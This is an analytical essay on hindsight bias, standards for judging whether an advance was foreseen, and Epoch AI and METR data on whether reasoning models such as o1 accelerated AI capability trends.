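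Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged from it how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one outcome as the true one. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four endings were false.

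| Outcome of the war | Probability from students who knew no ending | Probability from students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff tested hindsight bias in six versions of an experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The probability rose by 10.8 percentage points on average, and the odds roughly doubled. Measured in odds, the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed less likely, so hindsight bias should be strongest for the AI advances that surprised people most.

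Seeing an event happen can be a good reason to assign a higher probability to it happening again. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown mixture, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The first four draws give two red and two blue, and the fifth is blue. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue was 50% before the fifth draw and is 4/7, or about 57%, afterwards. The 57% is the right estimate for the next ball, but foreseeability concerns the 50%, because nobody could have justified the higher figure before the fifth draw. Roese and Vohs (2012) draw the same distinction in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research. Later knowledge should inform present and future decisions, but it becomes a source of error when people use it to judge what somebody should have known earlier.

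Fischhoff tested whether people can set aside their knowledge of an outcome. He gave 80 new students a reported outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. On average, they rated its probability 9.2 points higher than students who had not been told an outcome. Another 94 students had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and those told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who were not. Guessing how uninformed students answered is much like working out what a competent reasoner would have thought at an earlier date.

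The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the account, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who knew no ending. Similarly, once people know which AI method succeeded, the early papers on it probably stand out from the hundreds that led nowhere.

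### Remembering one's own forecasts

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested whether forecasters make this error even when they only have to remember what they predicted. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Some time after the trip, the researchers asked the same students, without warning, to give the same probabilities again, from memory if possible. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

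About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving these events a higher probability than they had. The share was 67% after about two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events the students believed had not happened, where 57% tended to remember giving a lower probability than they had.

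The students reported that 10% of the events they had called impossible went on to happen, along with 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But judged by the forecasts they remembered, hardly any event below 30% had happened, so few of the outcomes seemed surprising. Fischhoff and Beyth explain that this matters for learning because a person who gave an event 30% but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare better for events at 50%, and the next one at 30% will surprise her again.

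### The size of the effect

Two meta-analyses find a modest hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (*d* = 0.39). The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35. If the judgments follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

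Both analyses found larger effects for trivia questions than for other material, so the averages may overstate the bias in judgments about real events. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimate that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what they learn about the outcome.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people answer as if they did not know the outcome, with 890 participants, and found a *d* of 0.60. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, the same team repeated a related experiment from 1977 and found a *d* of 0.40. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant effect in a preregistered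 study of 431 people in Brazil, and a *d* of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The third attempt, by Pinto (2024), also failed, but its title and stated result are so similar to those of the Brazilian study that it may not be independent evidence.

The hindsight effect is probably real, but it is too small to explain every claim that an advance was obvious. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 3% to about 6%, which is far from "everyone saw it coming". Laboratory subjects all read the same 150 words, but people looking back on a real advance can also choose which papers, remarks and graphs to consider. That choice can distort their judgment by much more than ten percentage points.

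### Three beliefs under one name

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three parts: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), thinking the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"), and thinking one could personally have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). The evidence that these parts are separate was still sparse when they wrote, but it is easy to see how a person could hold one belief without another. She might think that computers were bound to master Go eventually and still doubt that she could have named the year.

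Of the parts of hindsight bias, only distorted memory of earlier predictions can be checked directly, by comparing the memory with a record. The sense that an outcome was inevitable comes largely from having a causal explanation for it, and grows stronger as the explanation gets better. Even a surprising outcome can strengthen the bias if people then find a convincing explanation. This makes it harder to judge whether an AI advance was foreseeable, because researchers usually publish explanations soon after a major advance.

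People's motives also affect whether they believe they could have foreseen an event. Those who were in control when something went wrong tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. When a company's model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the company has a reason to call the ability unforeseeable and its critics have a reason to call it obvious, so neither claim is worth much without a record of what people predicted beforehand.

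The bias can also affect when an event seems to have become predictable. *Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) describes experiments with blurred pictures that slowly become clear. Once people know what a picture shows, they think they could have recognized it much earlier than they or others actually did. If the same happens with AI research, people will tend to think an advance became predictable earlier than it did.

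### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce it.

To reduce hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs recommend explaining how things could have turned out differently. In one study, physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias than the others, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives are enough. People who have to think of ten find it hard and may take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never plausible.

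In the 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects. That result averages many kinds of attempt, so one method could still work. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, also notes that earlier attempts had largely failed, but tried giving mock jurors a prompt before they heard the evidence. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, this reduced the bias significantly. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias, since the 1991 meta-analysis found less of it among experts and the 2004 one found no difference.

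The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) suggests that people investigating intelligence failures ask whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information. An investigator who thinks the evidence clearly pointed to a jump in AI capability can ask whether it would have explained a plateau just as well. If so, it didn't favour the jump.

### The L'Aquila trial

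Italian courts had to distinguish a bad outcome from a bad judgment after an earthquake destroyed much of L'Aquila on April 6, 2009, and killed 309 people. Small tremors had shaken the city for months, and six days before the earthquake a commission of experts had met to assess the danger. In October 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

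Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, attribute this verdict to hindsight bias, arguing that the court expected the group to have known more than anyone could have before the earthquake. However, the court convicted the men for their assessment, not simply for failing to predict the earthquake. Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016) reports that the judge found the assessment superficial and said it had wrongly reassured people. Prosecutors said reassuring statements by De Bernardinis had persuaded residents to sleep indoors that night, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

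A person can give false reassurance about an event that nobody could have predicted. If the evidence supports the view that an earthquake is unlikely but possible, telling people there is nothing to fear is wrong whether or not one follows. A fair judge should therefore be able to call the assessment inadequate even if the tremors had died away.

In November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, as Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports. Italy's Court of Cassation made the acquittals final on November 20, 2015. INGV, the national institute for geophysics and volcanology, says the court confirmed that the six had committed no crime. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). His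 reassurances were at the centre of the case, and his was the only conviction that survived. This outcome fits the distinction between failing to foresee an event and misinforming people about a risk, though it doesn't prove that hindsight bias caused the first verdict.

### Trends and precursors found afterwards

Hindsight can also bias verdicts on discontinuity, even though they rest on arithmetic, because somebody has to choose the metric, the curve and the starting date, and usually does so after seeing the new result. Three plausible metrics, two curves and two starting dates give twelve possible verdicts. If each had an independent 20% chance of being "no break", the chance of at least one such verdict would be 93%. Real verdicts are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a person who wants to find a smooth trend, or a break, still has many chances to do so.

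Revised data create a similar problem. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the recent doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Suppose a new model has six times the time horizon of the best model from a year before. It would be about two months ahead of the trend at the old rate and nearly four weeks behind it at the new one. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but anyone who compares a model with the trend should say which estimate they used and when METR published it.

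Yudkowsky's claim that one can always find a precursor afterwards depends on the same freedom of choice. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was already close to a self-sustaining chain reaction an hour before it reached one. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky argues that these precursors did not have a correspondingly large share of the effect.

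If people would find a precursor after either a smooth or an abrupt advance, then finding one is not evidence that progress was smooth. The same reasoning weakens claims that an advance was foreseeable because an old paper contained a similar idea, since most advances have such a paper.

A gradualist can reply that a trend named in advance differs from one chosen afterwards, because it can fail. For example, Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that it will not, because he expected output to stay close to its usual growth until the world changed suddenly. They therefore made opposite predictions about a measure fixed in advance. The chess trend that Russell and Norvig extended in 1995 could also have failed, but it held.

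This reply answers the charge that gradualists can explain away any result, but it has limits. Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption would keep AI from affecting economic output much for a long time, so output could stay smooth while AI capability jumped. Christiano's test may also not produce a result until takeoff is under way. A gradualist who names ten trends in advance and later mentions only the one that held has done no better than someone who looks for a smooth graph afterwards.

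### Standards for "foreseen"

A record from before the event is the minimum, but it leaves room for vague predictions, lucky guesses and generous readings. A claim that deserves full credit should meet seven conditions:

1. There is a dated public record. Without one, the only evidence is memory, and the Nixon study shows how memories drift. It should be the original, because retellings introduce mistakes. For example, GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* credits the Gurkha experiment to Fischhoff and Beyth, although Fischhoff published it alone.
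2. The description is specific enough to fail. "AI will get better at mathematics" fits almost any future, so its success says little about the person who wrote it.
3. The forecaster states a probability. Someone who writes that a thing "could" happen can claim a success if it does and admit no error if it doesn't.
4. There is a time window. Without one, a prediction that has not come true is always still pending.
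5. The forecaster's full list of predictions is available, with the misses. Otherwise a lucky guess can pass for insight.
6. Someone has compared the predictions with a simple baseline, such as extending the trend or assuming no change. This keeps a forecaster from getting credit for what a ruler and a graph would have shown.
7. Where possible, the judge does not know the outcome. A judge who knows it may read a loose prediction as a description of what happened.

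These conditions are hard even for professionals to meet. The Center for the Study of Intelligence chapter describes an attempt to test how well CIA analysts remembered their own estimates. The test required estimates with a numerical probability and a clear outcome, which were rare.

Judges who don't know the outcome are hard to find for a famous advance, but Fischhoff's design suggests a way to approximate them. A researcher could give several judges from outside the field an old prediction and four possible outcomes, only one of them real, all described in the same detail. If the judges think the prediction fits the false outcomes just as well, its match with the real one is little evidence that the advance was foreseen. This method works better for a technical result than for a widely reported victory.

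Published scorings of past futurists meet only some of the conditions. Kott and Perconti scored books published in the 1990s and used judges who had not made the predictions. But the judges knew which technologies existed by 2020, and they did not have to check when each had arrived. Mullins used a time window and a baseline. Only the comparison with the baseline shows that the expert forecasts did worse than random guessing.

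Brundage judged his own 2017 forecasts, but he had little room to be generous about his Atari forecast because he had specified a range of scores, a deadline and a probability. An independent judge matters less when a prediction is this clear.

### One hit in twenty

Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 predictions and gives each an 80% chance. One comes true. Suppose also that similar predictions came true 5% of the time in the past, so a simple baseline gives each of hers a 5% chance. Surprise, measured in bits, shows how each did:

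| | Forecaster (80% each) | Baseline (5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the one hit | 0.3 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Surprise at the 19 misses | 44.1 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Total | 44.4 bits | 5.7 bits |

Across all 20 predictions, she scores almost 39 bits worse than the baseline, even though she gained four bits on the hit by giving it sixteen times the baseline's probability. The hit looks impressive only if the other 19 predictions are ignored. A person making 20 guesses, each with a 5% chance of coming true, would have a 64% chance of at least one hit.

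Adding up the bits assumes that the predictions are independent. If all 19 failed for one reason, such as a funding crisis, they are closer to one large mistake than to 19 separate ones. She would then deserve a milder verdict, but the single hit would still not show that she could foresee advances of this kind.

Even when someone discloses all their predictions, a correct one may still be luck. If 200 people each make one prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will be right, and that person will have a perfect record. Judging a correct prediction therefore requires knowing roughly how many other people were making similar ones. When many were, the fact that somebody predicted the advance is poor evidence that a competent reasoner should have expected it.

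### Credit for an argument without a date

These standards would exclude some of what people rightly call foresight. Suppose an engineer wrote in 1945 that any ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic would have to travel at nearly 7,000 knots. She gave no probability, and no date because that depended on budgets and wars. But she correctly worked out the kind of advance and the size of the jump. It would be unreasonable to give her no credit while giving full credit to someone who made a lucky guess of "1957".

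Good arguments for an event look better once it has happened. Roese and Vohs found that a convincing causal story makes an outcome seem inevitable. Physicists in 1985 also had an argument that superconductivity above about 30 kelvin was impossible, and it would probably have looked like foresight if the record temperature had stopped rising.

So an argument deserves credit only if it was recorded before the event, others could have checked its steps at the time, and those steps describe what caused the advance. The engineer's calculation would meet this standard, since it uses ordinary physics and the distance across an ocean, but a remark that computers keep improving would not count as an explanation of AlphaGo.

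Another objection is that secrecy often prevents people inside a company from publishing their forecasts. They can still leave a sealed, dated copy with an outside party and open it later, provided they reveal all the forecasts and not only the successful ones.

Grades of credit can allow for cases like these without treating every early mention as a forecast:

| Grade | What exists from before the event | Example |
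|---|---|---|
| Full forecast | A specific event, a time window and a probability, with the forecaster's other predictions open to scoring | Brundage's forecast for Atari games in 2017 |
| Dated prediction | A specific event and a date, but no probability or no full list | Russell and Norvig's prediction about chess |
| Sound argument | Reasons that others could have checked, but no date | The imaginary missile engineer |
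| Idea | A description of the kind of advance, without reasons or a date | Leinster's 1946 story about networked home computers |
| No credit | Only recollections, or connections that people drew afterwards | Bowling's 2015 remark about Go |

Comparing a forecast with a baseline affects how much credit the forecaster deserves, not whether the advance was foreseen. Brundage extended a trend by eye, as Russell and Norvig had done, so their successes reflect the trends more than any special insight.

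The order of the middle grades is debatable, since a strong argument can be worth more than a predicted date given without reasons. It also helps to grade the kind, method, size and date of an advance separately.

The lowest grade will sometimes be unfair. Brundage reported that Bowling had told him superhuman Go would take at most five years, but he published the remark about a year later, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. There is no particular reason to doubt his account, but an outsider cannot tell an accurate memory from an honest mistake. If Bowling had posted the same sentence in 2015, it would count as a dated prediction.

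## Reasoning models judged on both questions

Two years of data since o1's release in September 2024 allow a fairly good test of whether reasoning models broke the trend, but it is harder to judge whether they were foreseeable.

### Testing for a faster trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several sets of mathematics problems, and a similar index from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, like the one for the Royal Navy's ships. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows for both a jump in level and a change in slope.

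A more flexible curve will nearly always fit old data better, so the researchers scored the curves on data they had not yet used. They fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its error on models released in the following months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They chose in advance to use the error over six months as the main measure.

The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four metrics, where reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration. These conclusions held under several ways of preparing the data, including one that keeps more frequent releases from being mistaken for faster progress.

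However, several curves that bend smoothly upwards predicted almost as well on each metric. A quadratic has no break, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up in one step. The researchers also sorted the models into two groups after everyone knew that reasoning models had done well. Scoring on later data penalizes a curve that is too flexible, but it can't fully correct for a hypothesis suggested by hindsight.

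The three metrics that agree are not independent, either. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, and it closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. All three may also share a bias, because people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. If newer benchmarks contain more problems with many steps, they will give reasoning models an advantage, and part of the measured acceleration will come from the tests. Much of the work people want from AI also has many steps, though, which would make this bias matter less.

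Epoch AI itself cautions that the three metrics mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and where developers have concentrated their training. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for in the same way. Its steady trend could mean that the acceleration is narrower than it appears from the other metrics. It could also mean very little, since only about a year of WeirdML V2 data predates reasoning models.

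The term "reasoning model" also covers several changes made within a few months of each other. Developers did more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute on each answer, and had them write out long chains of reasoning. The trend lines cannot show which of these changes mattered most.

### How far ahead of the trend o1 was

In September 2026 Epoch AI published new fitted lines for the ECI, which make it possible to separate the jump from the change in slope. On the day of o1's release, the line for non-reasoning models stood at 132.6 and the line for reasoning models at 137.3. The first was rising by about 6.4 points a year and the second by about 14.2. The gap between them *t* years after the release is therefore

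$$4.7 + 7.8\,t \text{ points.}$$

The initial gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the gap had grown to about 18 points, or nearly three years at that rate, so most of it came from the change in slope. Reasoning models improved at about 2.2 times the old rate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* treats this comparison as meaningful, even though the slopes themselves are not.

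The nine-month figure depends heavily on which earlier trend one extends. The best ECI score on release day belonged to o1-mini, a smaller model that came out alongside o1-preview and scored 136.6. The previous record was 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Three defensible choices of the earlier rate give very different answers:

| Earlier trend | Points per year | How far ahead o1-mini was |
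|---|---|---|
| Records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 3.0 | 2 years |
| Line through all non-reasoning records (March 2023 to February 2025) | 6.4 | 8 months |
| Records from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (February to June 2024) | 11.4 | 4 months |

The first and third rows use AI Impacts' formula, which draws its line between two points and so is sensitive to errors in either. GPT-4's score is especially uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. The middle row uses more data, but some of it comes from after the release.

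It would also have been hard to identify a break when o1-mini was released in mid-September 2024, even if the ECI had existed then. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next non-reasoning record reached almost 138 at that point, so o1-mini was inside it. The full o1, released in December, scored 142.7 and was clearly outside.

On METR's time horizon, o1-preview was roughly a month behind the trend. According to figures from METR's older task set that Epoch AI reproduces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 18.7 minutes in June 2024, and o1-preview reached 22.2 minutes in September. That is a quarter of a doubling in 84 days, compared with about 0.4 of a doubling at METR's trend rate of one every 207 days. In October a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes. The full o1 reached 39 minutes in December, about six weeks ahead of the trend.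 These estimates are rough (the interval for o1-preview runs from 12 to 41 minutes), but they show no leap comparable to the one on the AIME.

### A bend that came too early

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have begun in September 2024, but an earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, estimated that it began on April 8, 2024. The analysis fitted two connected lines to the record ECI scores, with the meeting point chosen to give the best fit. Progress was 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 19, 2024, so it ended before any reasoning model was on the market. Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method found a smaller acceleration of 40%, beginning in October 2024.

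The early date could simply be a product of the method. Because the two lines had to meet, the fit could not show a jump, and a jump has to go somewhere. Suppose the September 2026 lines are exactly right, so that progress jumped by 4.7 points on September 12, 2024, and then sped up. If we extend the faster line backwards, it meets the slower one when

$$4.7 + 7.8\,t = 0, \qquad t \approx -0.6 \text{ years,}$$

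which is early February 2024. A fit that forbids jumps would tend to put the bend somewhere around there, even though nothing had changed at the time. An April date is therefore just what one might expect from a September jump.

But the scores also contain some evidence of a real change before September. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the ECI record rose by only 0.3 points, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. It then rose by 3.5 points in less than four months, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Non-reasoning models kept up that pace, gaining about 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. That is much closer to the reasoning models' 14 than to the fitted line's 6. The early plateau may be partly an error in GPT-4's score, and a few points either way would change this comparison considerably, but a single slow line still describes the non-reasoning models poorly.

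One possible explanation is that some developers were already using reinforcement learning on programming tasks, without yet training models to reason at length. Some people suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was unusually good at software work. If they were right, the acceleration and o1 share a cause, and the acceleration did not start with o1. I don't think we can settle this from public data. As Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the faster trend seems to have begun just when people were saying that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was reaching its limits.

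The two estimates of the old rate, 8 and 6 points a year, differ at least partly because they cover different periods. The analysis with the April break starts in December 2021 and so includes the gains leading up to GPT-4, while the September 2026 update starts with GPT-4.

There was also reason to doubt that the faster rate would last. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies said in early 2025 that they could expand reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. The ECI does not yet show a slowdown. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. The September line gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval that ends at about 174,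 so the model was near the top of that interval and roughly five months ahead of the faster trend.

Bogaart and colleagues call this just one data point. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Tim H (2026) identifies a further weakness in how the new version treats perfect scores, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

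### The gain measured in training compute

The results so far track capability over time. In 2025 Epoch AI compared o1 with the inputs instead, asking how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed in pretraining to match it. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve *f* that gives the benchmark score of a GPT model from its training compute. They then read the curve backwards:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{score of the reasoning model})}{\text{training compute of the ordinary model}}$$

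For o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gain was about nine. Across all the science and mathematics benchmarks used, the central estimate was about ten, with a range from one to a hundred. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. Relative to training compute, o1 was therefore a substantial jump on these benchmarks, and plausibly a bigger one than the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

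Part of the gain came from another input, the compute a model uses to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and 10 to 20 times more again in its extended thinking mode. Epoch AI attributes roughly equal shares of the gain to training and to longer thinking. Because the gains multiply, each share of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2. A graph that counted both kinds of compute would show a smaller jump.

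The estimate is rough for other reasons too. Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and some benchmark questions may have been in the training data. Epoch AI also ignored other improvements in pretraining, which may have made the gain look too small.

### What outsiders could have predicted in mid-2024

Suppose a well-informed outsider had tried to predict o1 at the end of June 2024, using only published work. Three lines of research would each have supported a different part of her prediction.

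**Chain-of-thought prompting** is asking a model to write out its steps before it answers. In January 2022, a Google team led by Jason Wei showed that it raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 18% to 57% without further training. This was good evidence that better use of written steps should improve models' mathematics further, because it suggested that models could solve more problems than their quick answers showed.

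It was weaker evidence about the method. The prompt made the model imitate worked solutions, which left open whether training could teach it to produce better ones or notice its own mistakes. In October 2023 a team led by Jie Huang found that when models reviewed their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, their accuracy often fell. Retrospectives on o1's precursors rarely mention this result, but in mid-2024 it was a fair reason to doubt that longer thinking would keep helping.

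**Search in game-playing programs** gave better support for the method. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned Go by reinforcement learning, with no human games to copy. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the first move its network suggested. That gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one in favor of the version with search. So by 2017, a system trained by trial and error had already become much stronger when it searched before moving.

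But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can simulate the consequences of a move and can check exactly whether it has won. A mathematics problem with a known answer provides the same kind of success signal, but a request for a good short story does not. The analogy was also misleading about method. A forecaster who predicted "AlphaGo for language" would have been right to expect reinforcement learning, but would probably also have expected, wrongly, a search through a tree of possible steps. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, reported that its attempts at such a search had not worked well. It succeeded with reinforcement learning on long, continuous chains of reasoning.

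**Measured trade-offs between training and inference compute** (the compute a model uses while answering) are the only one of the three that gave any numbers. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained many programs to play the board game Hex. He found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play. If that rate had applied to a language model that wrote 20 times as many tokens, the longer thinking would have been worth

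$$10^{\log 20/\log 15} \approx 13$$

times as much training compute. That is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of ten for reasoning models, but I would not make much of the match. Epoch AI's range runs from one to a hundred, so most reasonable guesses would have landed inside it, and half of its tenfold gain (on a log scale) came from training rather than from longer thinking. Nor was there a strong reason in 2024 to expect a rate from small Hex programs to hold for language models.

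In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI surveyed trade-offs of this kind more widely. They found that extra inference compute could replace much more training compute when answers were easy to check, because a model can then make many attempts and keep one that passes. A forecaster could have used this finding to predict that the largest gains would come in mathematics and programming, as they did.

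It left open how far the gains would carry over to tasks without a checkable answer. Even the evidence from after the release is mixed. Epoch AI compared reasoning and ordinary models on the benchmarks where it could, and found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of them. Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, or on a creative writing benchmark. But they did notably better on another test that uses images and on one that asks for creative, open-ended answers. Nearly a year after o1, Epoch AI concluded that it was still hard to predict how much reasoning would help on a particular benchmark, so an outsider in mid-2024 couldn't have predicted it either.

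The size of the gain was hard to predict even in mathematics. A tenfold gain in effective compute can raise a benchmark score by a few points or by sixty, depending on where the model starts on that benchmark's S-shaped curve. Predicting o1's 74% on the AIME would have required knowing both the gain in effective compute and the shape of the curve well above GPT-4o's level, and forecasters had only rough ideas of either.

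None of the three lines of research indicated when such a model would be released. If the outsider had expected one within the next two years, with every month equally likely, September 2024 would have had a probability of about 4%, or 4.6 bits of surprise. In July, Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry, and in late August The Information reported that it could launch in the autumn. A reader who then gave September a 25% chance would have had only two bits of surprise. The surprise fell because the public had learned more about one company's plans, while the research had hardly changed in those weeks.

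The case for the method also grew stronger that summer. On July 25 DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write computer-checked proofs, and a second system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. This extended the AlphaGo approach from games to mathematics, though only to a form of mathematics in which a program checks every step.

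These precedents don't show that anyone forecast the advance. In June 2023 Demis Hassabis told *Wired* that Google's coming Gemini models would combine strengths of AlphaGo with those of language models. By the standards for calling an advance foreseen, this was an idea rather than a forecast, because he stated no size, date or probability and was describing a different company's product.

### Verdicts on reasoning models

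**Did they break the trend?** In mathematics and programming, progress almost certainly sped up during 2024, to around twice the earlier rate on the ECI. This change in slope is much better established than a jump in level. o1's release probably brought a jump equal to some months of progress on the ECI, and it brought a very large jump on the AIME, but o1-preview showed no jump on METR's time horizon. It is uncertain how much of the acceleration was due to reasoning models, because progress in ordinary models seems to have sped up a little earlier.

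Better measurements of the models from 2023 and early 2024 would do the most to change this verdict. If GPT-4's true score were several points lower, the early plateau would disappear and the case for a change before September would be much weaker. A broad set of benchmarks outside mathematics and programming, with scores going back to 2022, could show that the acceleration was limited to those two fields. If progress fell back to about 6 points a year and stayed there, the faster trend would look like a long climb to a higher level.

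**Were they foreseeable?** By mid-2024 an outsider should have thought it more likely than not that language models would soon get much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning was one serious candidate for the method, alongside larger models, more mathematical training text and explicit search. An outsider could not have foreseen in any detail how large the gain would be or which tasks it would reach, and could have foreseen the date only in the last weeks beforehand, mainly through leaks. OpenAI's staff could have predicted all of this much better.

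Dated forecasts from before September 2024 that gave a method, a score and a probability would raise the estimate for outsiders, provided the same forecasters' failed forecasts were also available. The estimate would also rise if a language model trained only on text up to June 2024 picked reinforcement learning on reasoning from a list of approaches that had looked equally promising. A count of the promising approaches from those years that failed could lower it. If there were dozens, each with precedents as good as these, even the method was less foreseeable than it now seems.

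## Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 compared with results

Forecasters have now scored many of their predictions for 2025 and 2026, and the misses have different causes. Some people extrapolated the wrong trend, for example by extending a slow rate when a faster one had already begun. In other cases the trend changed after the forecast. Sometimes the metric was poorly linked to the event people wanted to predict, so even a perfect forecast of the metric would have been a bad guide. Only a change of trend after the forecast involves a new discontinuity, so a surprise alone is weak evidence of one.

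### One year ahead

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked its readers to forecast the year's best benchmark scores, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, which raised two of the starting scores.

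| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

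FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to about 40% in roughly a year, and the median forecast was within one point of the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the true value, which is close to the 80% that good calibration requires. So this group foresaw the capability jump and gave a numerical forecast for a specific date. They were not typical, since half of them expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Much of their accuracy also depended on the news about o3. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before that news and about 10% too high afterwards.

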